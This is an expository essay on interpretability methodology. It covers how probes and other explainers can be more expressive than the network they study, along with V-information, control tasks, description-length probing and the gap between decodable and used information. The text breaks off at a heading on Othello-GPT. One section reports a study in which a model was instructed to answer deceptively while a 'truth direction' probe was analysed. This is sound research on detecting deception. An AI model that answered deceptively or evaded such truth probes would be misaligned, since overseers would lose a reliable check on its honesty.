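# When an explanation method is more expressive than the neural network it explains

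## What does it mean for an explainer to be more expressive than the network?

Interpretability research tries to find out what neural networks learn and how they arrive at their outputs. A trained network has millions or billions of parameters, and inspecting them directly reveals very little. Researchers therefore fit a second model, called an *explainer*, to the network's internal numbers and study the explainer's results. An explainer's *expressivity* is the range of functions it can compute. If an explainer can perform operations that the network does not, a researcher may credit the network with a property that the explainer produced.

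### The operations of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), assigns each token a vector of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector that it holds at one layer and one token position, for a given input, is an *activation*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer as two additions:

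h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Researchers call the running total h the residual stream. Attention and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) each take it as input and add a vector to it, so an activation at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus the vectors that earlier components added.

A *primitive* is one of the basic operations that make up a network, and a transformer has only a few kinds. A linear map forms weighted sums of a vector's entries. An MLP applies a linear map, then a nonlinear function to each resulting number separately, then a second linear map. The nonlinear function may be piecewise linear, like the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, or smooth, like the GELU. Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head uses linear maps to form a query, a key and a value at every position. The dot product of one position's query with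 another's key gives a score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head uses these weights to sum the values. Normalisation rescales an activation to a standard size.

Current models vary these parts, and one variation matters a good deal for what follows. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, describe a 1.6-billion-parameter model that normalises the residual stream before attention and again before the MLP, and whose MLP is of a type called SwiGLU. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) gives the formula for this type:

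MLP(x) = W_down [SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x]

Here SiLU(t), a smooth function similar to the ReLU, is t times the sigmoid of t, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A SwiGLU layer can therefore multiply two quantities computed from the same activation.

Explainers of activations differ enormously in size. A *probe* is a classifier or regressor trained to predict a named property, such as a word's part of speech, from frozen activations. A *sparse autoencoder* rebuilds each activation from a few active entries of a wide dictionary. A *transcoder* predicts a layer's output from its input, again with few active entries, so it can serve as a readable substitute for the layer. An *alignment map* re-expresses activations in new coordinates and pairs some of these with the variables of a known algorithm. Researchers can also use a whole language model as an explainer by inserting an activation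 into it, asking a question in English, and taking the answer as a description. The smallest probe computes one weighted sum, while a language model may have billions of parameters.

### Encoded, extractable, used

The claim that a network "represents" a property is ambiguous between at least three claims. A property is *encoded* in an activation if some function, however complicated, recovers it. It is *extractable* by a stated class of functions if a function in that class recovers it. And it is *used* if it affects the output through the network's normal computation. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, draw much the same lines across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science. They separate states that carry information, states that hold it in a usable format, and states that a system actually uses. (They add a fourth aspect, whether the information is relevant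 to the system's goals.)

Encoding is a very weak condition. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a standard decoder-only transformer almost surely gives any two different prompts different activations at the last token. The proof assumes smooth (real-analytic) components, random initialization from a continuous distribution, and a finite number of gradient-descent steps. The parameter settings that give two prompts the same activations then form a set of measure zero, and training never moves a network into it. The team also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same activations.

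It follows that the last activation encodes every property that the prompt determines, including its topic, its grammar, whether the letter "e" occurs an even number of times, and any checksum of the text. This doesn't mean the network has computed all of these, and the theorem doesn't show that they are easy to recover. Nikolaou and colleagues give an algorithm that reconstructs the exact prompt, but it needs the activations at every position of a layer and works by running the network on one candidate token after another. They leave efficient recovery from only the last activation to future work.

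*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) starts from a similar premise. If different sentences always yield different activations, then the activations of BERT, an early transformer, hold exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence itself. On this view, a researcher who wants to measure that information should use the best-performing probe available, however complex, because finding the structure in the activations is the same as learning the task. This seems correct as a claim about encoding, but it also means that a question about encoding alone is hardly worth asking of a network. The paper itself calls for a formal account of how easy a property is to extract.

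Extractability is more informative, but it does not show that the network uses the information. *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) describes this problem with a term from neuroscience, "decoding from the retina". A good enough decoder could identify objects from retinal signals, but this would not show that the retina recognises objects. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which decoders recovered the category of a seen object from many parts of the human visual system, though only some of those signals predicted how people categorised it.

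Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) state in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* that extractability is necessary for use, but not sufficient. They call an encoding functional if the model relies on it for its predictions, and spurious if a probe can read it but the model does not rely on it. Encoding is always necessary for use, because a network cannot use what its activations do not encode. But extractability by a particular class of functions is necessary only if that class covers whatever the rest of the network does with the activation. For example, a later nonlinear layer may use a property that no linear probe can extract.

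### Measuring what a class of functions can extract

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply the standard measure. Let R be the activation, A the property, and V a class of functions that turn an activation into a probability for each value of A. The V-information from R to A is

I_V(R → A) = H_V(A) − H_V(A | R)

H_V(A | R) is the lowest average cross-entropy that any function in V can reach when it receives the activation. Cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ q, where q is the probability that the function gave to the correct value. For a single prediction, −log₂ q is close to zero if the function was confident and correct, one bit if it made a fifty-fifty guess, and large if it was confident and wrong. H_V(A) is the same quantity for functions that ignore the activation. The difference, H_V(A) − H_V(A | R), measures in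 bits how much the activation helps an observer limited to V predict the value. Xu and colleagues require V to include the option of ignoring the activation, so the difference is never negative.

If V contains every possible function, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information, the classical measure of how much one variable reveals about another. "Encoded" is thus the limiting case of "extractable". When V is restricted, the two measures behave very differently, which Xu and colleagues illustrate with encryption. An encrypted message has the same mutual information with any topic as its plain text, since unlimited computation could decrypt it. For a reader without that computation, its V-information is close to zero. Decrypting the message raises its V-information, but under Shannon's data-processing inequality, no processing of a message can raise its mutual information with anything.

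A network can make a property easier to extract from one layer to the next, which is much of what its layers are for, but an explainer's own operations can do the same after the network has finished. If the property has finitely many values and V includes every constant prediction, the first term equals the ordinary entropy of A, so enlarging V can raise the score but never lower it. Switching to a more flexible probe may therefore increase the number of bits even though the network is unchanged.

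In practice, nobody can search all of V, so researchers train one probe on a finite sample and measure its loss. Xu and colleagues give a bound on the resulting error that grows with the complexity of V and shrinks with the number of examples. A very flexible probe may therefore fit chance patterns in its training data, which control tasks with random labels can expose.

### A two-bit example

A small invented network illustrates the distinctions. Its activation is h = (a, b), where a and b are independent and each equals +1 or −1 with equal chance. Its output is y = 2a + b. The network has no other parts, so nothing in it computes the product ab.

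The product ab is encoded, since anyone who has a and b can multiply them. It can even be recovered from the output. The output y is 3, 1, −1 and −3 on the four inputs, and ab equals (y² − 5)/4 in every case.

A linear probe for ab computes a score s = w₁a + w₂b + c and passes it through a sigmoid, so a positive score means "ab is probably +1". The margin, ab·s, is positive when the probe favors the correct value of ab and negative when it favors the wrong one. The probe's loss on an input is log₂(1 + e^(−margin)). Because a² = b² = 1, the margin equals w₁b + w₂a + c·ab. Each of b, a and ab averages to zero over the four inputs, so the average margin is zero whatever the weights. The loss is a convex function of the margin, so its average cannot be lower than its value at the average margin, which is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. A probe with all weights at zero reaches exactly 1 bit by always guessing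 fifty-fifty, so H_V(ab | h) = 1. The entropy of ab is also 1 bit, so the linear probe extracts 0 bits.

A probe that can also use the product of its inputs can compute the score k·ab. As k grows, its loss falls towards zero, so H_V(ab | h) = 0 and the probe extracts the full bit.

Judged by accuracy, the linear probe would have looked partly successful. With w₁ = w₂ = 1 and c = −1, it classifies three of the four inputs correctly, but its margins are 1, 1, 1 and −3, so the single error is as large as the three successes together. A linear probe can reach 75% accuracy on a property of this kind even when there are zero extractable bits.

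| Property of h = (a, b) | Entropy | Linear probe extracts | Probe with products extracts | Does the network compute it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | Yes, as a term of the output |
| "a and b are both +1" | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits | No |
| ab | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | No |

The middle row shows why linear probes can't be assumed safe. A threshold on a + b picks out the case where both are +1, so the linear probe extracts everything there is to extract. But the threshold comes from the probe's sigmoid, and the network itself has none.

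Real networks are also messier than this one. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, compares informal experiments in which linear probes are used to read the "exclusive or" of two unrelated features, the logical counterpart of ab. Some participants found it readable in language models. One reported over 90% accuracy on the separate features but no more than 75% on the combination. A commenter suggested that interference caused the positive results: if a network computes a slightly differently whenever b is present, a linear probe can pick up the difference. Even a small difference can be enough. If the toy network's activation had a third entry equal to 0.01ab, which the output ignored, a linear probe with a large enough weight would extract the full bit about ab, although ab would still have no effect on y.

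When the product probe succeeds on the original network, the network supplies a and b, and the probe multiplies them. This division is easy to see because there are only two bits and both are known. When a trained explainer succeeds on a network with thousands of dimensions, there is no obvious way to tell how much of the success is due to the network.

### More expressive than which part?

The verdict on the toy network depended on its having nothing after h except a weighted sum. Suppose a SwiGLU layer came next. Two hidden units would be enough to compute the product exactly, because SiLU(t) − SiLU(−t) = t, and therefore

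SiLU(a)·b + SiLU(−a)·(−b) = ab

A probe that multiplies two inputs a and b is more expressive than a linear readout, but it has no advantage over a SwiGLU layer in computing the product ab. An ordinary ReLU layer can also compute this product when a and b are each ±1, since ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(−a − b) − 1 then equals ab.

Expressivity is relative to a component, so calling an explainer "too expressive" is incomplete without saying which component it is being compared with. Several later layers together can compute more than any one of them, so a probe that is more expressive than the next layer may still be less expressive than the next ten combined. Ivanova and colleagues make a related criticism of the common preference for linear probes. Researchers defend these probes as a model of what the next stage can read, but most layer-to-layer steps in a language model are nonlinear. One response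 is to build the explainer from the same kinds of operations as the network. *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training* (2020) did this with a decoder that uses affine maps (linear maps plus a constant) and elementwise nonlinearities. In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into a rule that a probe should mirror the component under study.

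However, shared primitives do not guarantee equal expressivity. Suppose researchers take an activation from layer 20 of a 32-layer model and insert it at layer 1 of an identical copy, which then answers questions about it. The copy applies 31 more layers to that activation, while the original network applies only 12.

A component could also compute functions with other weights that it does not compute with its trained weights. If we change the toy network's output to y = 2a, a linear readout could still use b, but its weight on b is now zero, so b has no effect on the output. A linear probe still extracts b in full. The probe therefore finds a property that the network does not use, even though the probe and the readout belong to the same class of functions.

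## Does a successful probe show what the model uses?

A probe's accuracy can mislead in two ways. The probe may learn the task from its own training labels, so that its score reflects its capacity more than anything the network computed. Or it may read information that is easy to extract from the activation but has no effect on the output, like the bit b in the toy network whose output was y = 2a. Researchers first developed tests for memorisation, and these tests cannot show whether the network uses the information the probe reads.

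### Random labels as a test of memorisation

The standard test comes from Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They studied ELMo, an early language model with two recurrent layers that process each sentence in both directions. Probes could predict a word's part of speech from ELMo's activations with about 97% accuracy. But many words nearly always take the same tag, so a probe that can identify the word from the activations can output the tag that word had in the training data. In that case, the network has supplied only the word's identity.

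Hewitt and Liang therefore built a control task in which the only thing to learn is a dictionary that maps each word to a tag. A word type is a distinct word, and a token is one occurrence of it, so "the cat saw the dog" has five tokens but four types. For each type, Hewitt and Liang drew one of 45 tags at random, with about the same frequencies as in real text. They then gave that tag to every occurrence of the type, whatever the context. For example, "cat" might be labeled a preposition everywhere. They trained a new probe of the same design on the same activations with these labels, and tested it on sentences it had not seen.

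ELMo's training contains no information about the random tags, and the tag of one word type does not predict the tag of another. The probe has to identify each word from its activation and memorise that word's tag separately. It can do this only for types in its own training data, and can do no better than chance on the rest. The best possible score is therefore the share of test tokens whose types occur in that data, plus a few correct guesses on the other tokens.

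A probe's selectivity compares the two tasks:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang ran the same comparison on a harder task, finding each word's grammatical head, the word it depends on in the sentence. The answer is a position, so they randomly assigned each word type one of three behaviours: always point to itself, to the first word, or to the last word. The simplest probe was linear for tags but bilinear for heads, meaning it scored each pair of words by multiplying their activations through a matrix of weights. The multilayer probes (MLPs) had hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units. All figures below are percentages for ELMo's first layer, with no restraint on the probe.

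| Probe | Tags: real | Tags: random | Selectivity | Heads: real | Heads: random | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (tags) or bilinear (heads) | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

(The running text of the paper gives the bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7, but its table assigns that figure to a version trained with dropout.)

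On tags, adding a hidden layer to the probe raised real accuracy by a tenth of a point and memorisation of random tags by more than twenty points. On heads, the probe with one hidden layer did slightly better on the random behaviours than on English grammar. Its real accuracy was still three points above the bilinear probe's, and Hewitt and Liang conclude that a bilinear function cannot extract some of ELMo's information about syntax. They accept that a researcher might prefer an MLP for that reason. Linear probes can memorise too, as their high score of 71% on random tags shows.

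Several ways of restraining a probe raised selectivity with little loss of accuracy. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the one-layer tag probe's selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and left its real accuracy at 97.2%. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity on tags, but it badly hurt accuracy on heads. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, worked better on heads. It raised the one-layer probe's selectivity from −0.7 to 6.2, though real accuracy fell from 92.3% to 90.5%. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular restraint at the time, but it did little for the MLPs' selectivity and even lowered that of the two-layer tag probe. Stopping training early had little effect on tags and helped somewhat on heads. None of the successful methods worked over a broad range of settings, so a researcher who wants a selective MLP has to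 search for settings that produce one.

Earlier studies had found part of speech slightly easier to read from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe gave the same result, with 97.2% accuracy on the first layer and 96.6% on the second. But its accuracy on random tags fell from 71.2% on the first layer to 65.2% on the second, so its selectivity rose from 26.0 to 31.4. Since the probe was the same in both cases, the difference must come from the activations, with word identity harder to read from the second layer. The first layer's small lead on real tags may therefore come from the probe identifying words more easily and memorizing their tags. The results for an untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's word vectors support this reading. Accuracy on real tags was 96.3%, almost as high as for the second layer, but selectivity was only 20.6.

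This is suggestive but not proof. A probe that could use word identity may not have relied on it, and the reversal does not hold everywhere, since the bilinear probe for heads was marginally more selective on the first layer (6.7 against 6.2). The result also shows that selectivity depends on both the probe's capacity to memorise and how easily word identity can be read from the activation.

Low selectivity is particularly hard to interpret because it shows that the probe could have memorised the answer, but not whether it did. Suppose each of the four possible activations in the toy network with two bits, a and b, is a "word type" with a random binary label. The four types can be labelled in sixteen ways. A probe that can use a, b and their product fits all sixteen, so it scores 100% on the control task and its selectivity for a is zero, even though the network uses a. The best linear classifier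 fits fourteen of the labellings perfectly and gets three of the four types right on the other two. It averages 96.9% on the control task, so its selectivity for a is 3.1 points.

### Is there anything wrong with learning the task?

Hewitt and Liang had asked whether a successful probe reveals linguistic structure in the activations or has merely learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues, in their paper on information-theoretic probing, call this a false dichotomy. Their argument splits a probe's cross-entropy into three parts. For a property A and an activation R,

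cross-entropy = H(A) − I(R; A) + D

H(A) is the entropy of the property, and I(R; A) is the mutual information between the property and the activation. D is the average gap (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the true label probabilities given the activation and the probabilities the probe assigns. D is never negative, so H(A) minus the cross-entropy is a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. This is why they advise using the best-performing probe, however complex it is.

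If contextual activations lose nothing about the sentence, I(R; A) is the same at every contextual layer, in both trained and untrained networks. H(A) is also constant, so by the equation, all differences between probes and between layers come from D, the probe's own error. D can shrink because the network has made the information easier to extract or because the probe does more of the computation, and accuracy does not show which. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) credits this decomposition to Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), who used it to connect the two sides of the dispute.

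Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks. A control task gives each word a single random label, so it lacks the ambiguity of real language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table with no learned parameters. Choosing probes for their selectivity therefore means choosing probes that memorise badly, even though memorising words is a large part of knowing a language.

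The two sides also disagree about a particular error. Hewitt and Liang noticed that their MLP often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, though the annotators labeled it singular. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. They suspect that the MLP picked up one cue for plurals and another for proper names, and combined them itself. Pimentel and colleagues answer that the MLP makes fewer errors overall, so it is less likely to mislead. But this doesn't seem to address the worry, because a probe that combines cues the network keeps apart misdescribes the network even when the resulting tag is correct.

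Their constructive proposal is more persuasive. They degrade the input instead of randomising the labels. A *control function* replaces each contextual activation with a vector that depends only on the word, and the *gain* is the mutual information this loses. They measured the gain for multilingual BERT in eleven languages, with fastText word vectors as the baseline. On part of speech, BERT did better than the baseline in only five languages. The gain in English was 0.16 bits out of 3.61, and the largest, in Korean, was 0.27 bits. On grammatical relations between pairs of words, BERT did better in all eleven languages, but by at most 12% of the total entropy. The true gain cannot be negative, but some of the estimates for part of speech were, which shows how much the probes' own errors matter. Still, the experiment makes it fairly clear that part of speech depends mostly on the word itself,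 so it was a poor choice of property for finding out what a network does with context.

### Putting a price on the probe

A probe can achieve high accuracy by doing the network's work itself, and one remedy is to count that work against the probe's score. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, treat the probe as a compression scheme. A sender has the activations and the labels, a receiver has only the activations, and the sender must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. A good probe reduces the bits needed for the labels because the receiver can use it to predict most of them. But the receiver does not have the probe to begin with, so the bits needed to convey it also count toward the message length.

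They calculate this cost in two ways. The *variational code* sends the probe's weights explicitly and sends the less certain weights at lower precision. The *online code* never sends the weights. The sender transmits a first small block of t₁ labels with no prediction at all, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both parties then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue:

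L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i+1)

Here pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct labels of the next block. Voita and Titov's blocks ended at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% of the data and so on up to 100%. A probe that needs many examples before it predicts well produces a longer code, because its early mistakes add to the total. A probe can learn a real regularity from a few examples, but not a table of random tags.

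They repeated Hewitt and Liang's tag experiment on ELMo with the two-layer MLP:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real tags | Accuracy: random tags | Online code: real tags | Online code: random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors (no context) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kbits | 302 kbits |
| First contextual layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kbits | 515 kbits |
| Second contextual layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kbits | 717 kbits |

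On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, presumably because a real tag can depend on context and a random one never does. But the random tags took almost twice as many bits to encode. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on this layer. Accuracy was higher on the random task in eight of them, while code length was shorter on the real task in all ten. Their variational method also prunes units that a probe does not need. On the first contextual layer, it cut the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for random ones.

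Code length also separates a trained network from an untrained one. On a larger set of part-of-speech labels, a probe reached 97.8% accuracy on ELMo's first layer and 95.7% on a copy whose contextual layers had random weights. The code lengths differed much more, at 192 and 294 kbits. Researchers later applied this comparison of trained and untrained networks to sparse dictionaries.

However, the method does not settle the question about ELMo's layers, because the real tags have a shorter code on the first layer but selectivity is higher on the second. Code length measures how easily a probe can learn the tags by any means, including recognising the word, whereas selectivity subtracts what the probe could gain by memorising words. A researcher has to decide which of the two to measure.

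Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) also point out in *Pareto Probing* that the variational code's penalty for complexity depends on a prior over weights, which one can choose to favour particular probes. They prefer to report the whole trade-off, so they train many probes of different complexity on the same activations and plot accuracy against complexity. A probe is *Pareto optimal* if no other probe is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The optimal probes form a curve for each kind of activation, and the area under it, which they call the Pareto hypervolume, summarises the trade-off in one number. For linear probes, they measure complexity by the rank of the weight matrix or by the sum of its singular values, a continuous stand-in for rank. For MLPs, they measure how well the probe fits training data with shuffled labels.

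Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show that simplicity alone is as bad a criterion as accuracy alone. The simplest useful probes did best on one-hot vectors, which only number the words of the vocabulary. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, one-hot and fastText vectors beat BERT on part-of-speech tagging at every level of probe complexity. This is not good evidence that one-hot vectors encode more grammar than BERT. The researchers attribute the result to the task, and show that a lookup table already tags 86% of English words correctly.

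They then turned to full dependency parsing, in which the probe must find the head of every word in a sentence, and removed the part of the parser that processes context. On this task the curves diverged. BERT's hypervolume in English was 0.57, against 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for one-hot vectors. BERT also led in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, though not in Marathi, where the data were scarce. Choosing a property that a probe cannot look up word by word seems to help more than any refinement of the score, although the shape of the curve still depends on how one measures complexity.

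### Control tasks in current research

Control tasks are now routine, but the problem they address remains. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues present control tasks as the baseline for judging a probe's accuracy and take high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) warns that a probe for grammatical category may still read the word's identity and predict the category from it.

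But researchers now use the name for experiments of very different strength. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports a probe that sorts the evidence given to a language model into three states. Across thirteen models the probe scored between 69% and 91%, but it scored about 33%, which is chance, when the labels were randomly shuffled. This confirms that the real labels are related to the activations, but it reveals little about the probe's capacity. If every example gets its own random label, nothing learned in training applies to new examples, so even an enormous probe will score at chance on them. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) has the same weakness. Its control gives each question in a visual benchmark a random answer letter, and cross-validation scores its probes on questions they did not train on. The resulting selectivity of more than 25 points cannot show that the probes were too weak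 to memorise.

Hewitt and Liang's design avoids this because word types recur, so a probe can memorise the random tag of "cat" in training and use it in testing. A useful control task needs some feature that recurs in this way, and the right feature depends on which shortcut the researcher suspects.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, adapt the idea well. They let a model reason step by step, took the activation at each generated token, and inserted it into a second run in which the model had to answer at once. They labelled an activation "recovering" if the second run gave the correct answer and "failed" otherwise, and trained linear probes to predict the label. The probes did well on 25 reasoning tasks. For Llama 3.1 8B, a probe ranked a random recovering activation above a random failed one 84% of the time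 on average, where chance is 50%. The suspected shortcut was position, because early activations recover the answer more often than late ones, so a probe could succeed by detecting how far into the reasoning an activation occurred.

The probes evidently read more than position, since they scored higher on average than two sets of control probes. The first set was trained on random labels, one for each position in the reasoning and the same for all questions, so a probe could learn them only by reading position. The second set was trained on the real labels shuffled among activations at the same position, which preserved the success rate at each position but removed any other link between activations and labels. The control probes averaged 0.62 and 0.55 respectively, compared with 0.84 for the real probes. All 50 real probes scored higher than their shuffled-label controls, though only barely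 for Qwen 2.5 7B on a test of causal judgement, where the real probe was close to chance.

Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, go further and define decodability as selectivity. They track twelve properties across 19 training checkpoints of two small language models. For properties of word pairs and triples, they assign the random labels to the whole pair or triple. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds a different control, a classifier that receives only short strings of characters from the input text. If that classifier does as well as the probe, surface features of the text may be enough to predict the property.

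A random-label control cannot reveal that a probe detects some other property that coincides with the intended one. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) took deductive, inductive and abductive problems from three benchmarks, and a linear probe on the model Qwen3-14B told the three kinds apart with 100% accuracy. The benchmarks also differ in vocabulary, length and number of answer options. When Sahoo and colleagues removed the linear traces of benchmark identity, option count and response length from the activations, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, which is chance level. They conclude that the separation came entirely from format.

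That conclusion is too strong. Each benchmark supplied exactly one kind of reasoning, so removing benchmark identity also removes the label, and accuracy would have collapsed even if the model represented each kind separately. The experiment does show that the original 100% accuracy was uninformative, because with one benchmark per class, no probe can distinguish "this is deduction" from "this came from the deduction benchmark".

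### Information the network does not need

Even if a probe is simple and selective, and the property coincides with nothing else, the network may not use that property. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) by training networks on tasks that certain properties could not help to solve.

Their main task was natural language inference, in which the network receives a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. Researchers had probed such networks for the tense of the main verb and for whether the subject and object were singular or plural, and had often taken success as a hint about how the networks solve the task. Ravichander and colleagues took a dataset of 392,702 pairs and kept only the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense could not help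 to tell the three answers apart. They made one similar subset with only singular subjects and another with only singular objects. For comparison, they trained the same networks on random subsets of equal size in which the property varied.

They then froze each network and trained an MLP probe with 200 hidden units to predict the property from single sentences. The words that signalled the property in the probe's training data did not appear in its test data, so the probe could not succeed by memorising words. Guessing would give 50%. These are the results for a recurrent network that averages its activations over the sentence:

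| Property | Probe accuracy, property varied in training | Probe accuracy, property held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Three other network designs gave similar results, and the largest gap in the twelve comparisons was 2.6 points. A researcher who saw only the probe's accuracy could not have told which networks had been trained on a task where tense might matter.

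Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which already contained information about tense and number from other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors and trained on the full dataset, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. But it stayed above chance and was again about the same whether or not tense had varied in training.

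A probe can detect information that a network does not need for its task, even when the network has no knowledge from pretraining. Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to judge whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter. They inserted a c, which was irrelevant to the answer, at a random place in half of the strings. A probe could still detect the c from the network's activations well above chance. Networks with lower-dimensional activations kept less of this information, while a larger probe did not reliably extract more of it. So the probe's capacity was not the main cause. The c was detectable because the networks had room to carry irrelevant information and the task did not require them to discard it.

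The experiment shows that the networks did not need the property, which is slightly weaker than showing that they did not use it, since a network could process tense unnecessarily. The automatic labels for tense and number agreed with the standard ones in only 88–89% of cases, so a few present-tense sentences were probably included by mistake. The networks were also small recurrent and bag-of-words models, not transformers. Despite these limits, a successful probe does not show that a network needs the property, because the artificial task alone is a counterexample.

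Recent work finds the same gap in transformers. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) studies cases where a language model picks the wrong answer from about fifty candidates. A linear probe on the model's final layer recovered the correct answer in 73.9% of these cases, 37 times the chance rate. The model's own output also comes from a linear readout of that layer, so the probe used the same kind of operation with different weights, as in the toy network that ignored b. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies vision transformers that count objects. Probes could read the count from the activations at the final layer's object positions, yet changing those activations did not affect the answer. In the middle layer, the activations at these positions did affect the answer, although probes could barely read the count from them.

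### A truth probe, taken apart

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) asked which parts of a model's activation a single probe depends on, and whether the model's answer depends on the same parts. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and instructed it to answer deceptively with "True" or "False". Their probe was an existing "truth direction", a list of weights that separates true from false statements with a score of 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

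They did this with a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 latents, each of which has a direction in activation space, and ranked the latents in two ways. The first ranking was by how closely a latent's direction aligns with the probe's weights. The second used the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False", which estimates how strongly a small change in the latent would change that preference. Only 2 of the top 16 latents and 12 of the top 100 appeared in both rankings, although this is far more overlap than expected by chance.

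Tiwari and colleagues then subtracted the contributions of groups of 16 latents from the activation. They measured how often the answer changed and how far the probe's score moved.

| What they removed | Answers that flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Latents high in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Latents most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Latents with the largest gradients | 5.4% | 0.06 |
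| Random latents | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The latents most aligned with the probe moved the probe's score three times as far as the shared latents did, but flipped half as many of the model's answers. A researcher who explained the model by listing the latents the probe weights most heavily would have identified mainly the parts that affect the probe's score.

However, the title claims more than the results support. When the team removed the probe's entire direction from the activation, 18.1% of the answers flipped, so the probe was reading something that affects the output. A different set of 16 latents, chosen by their contribution to the probe's score rather than by alignment alone, flipped 17.6%. The alignment ranking ignores how strongly a latent fires, which seems to be the source of the error. The contrast also narrowed when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the latents on half of the statements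 and tested them on the other half. Shared latents then flipped 12.2% of answers, and latents that ranked high only for the probe flipped 8.5%. All of these results come from one layer of one model. The flips went almost entirely from "True" to "False" and did not make the answers more accurate, so the shared latents do not control whether the model answers honestly.

A probe's weights are a poor guide to what the network represents, because a probe can give weight to parts of an activation that carry no signal. Suppose one entry of an activation holds a signal plus noise, s + n, and another holds only the noise, n. The best probe for s subtracts the second entry from the first, so it gives both entries weights of equal size, though the second alone reveals nothing about s. Mehrafarin and Konstas found that this matters in practice when they compared each probe's weights with the difference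 between the average recovering and the average failed activation. The probes were linear and had passed carefully designed controls, yet the median cosine similarity was 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen, where 1 would mean the same direction.

Selectivity cannot show whether the network uses what a probe finds, because it is calculated only from activations, real labels, random labels and a probe. It leaves out the later layers, which determine what the network does with the activation. In the toy network, the linear probe's selectivity for b is 3.1 points whether the output is 2a + b or just 2a, even though b has no effect on the output in the second case. Description length and Pareto curves also leave out the later layers. Taking those layers into account requires changing the activation and observing the output. Amnesic probing, which deletes what a probe can read and measures how much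 worse the network's predictions become, was an early attempt to do this systematically.

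## Do linear explainers miss real features?

Allowing only linear probes can help prevent a probe from doing part of the network's computation, but linear probes will miss any features that the network stores in a nonlinear form. Many researchers expect networks to store nearly everything they use linearly, with each concept represented as a direction in activation space. This is known as the *linear representation hypothesis*. One reason to expect it is that attention heads and MLPs both start by multiplying the activation by a matrix, so they can read anything that lies along a direction in one step. The best-known dispute about this hypothesis concerns a network trained on a board game.

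### Othello-GPT

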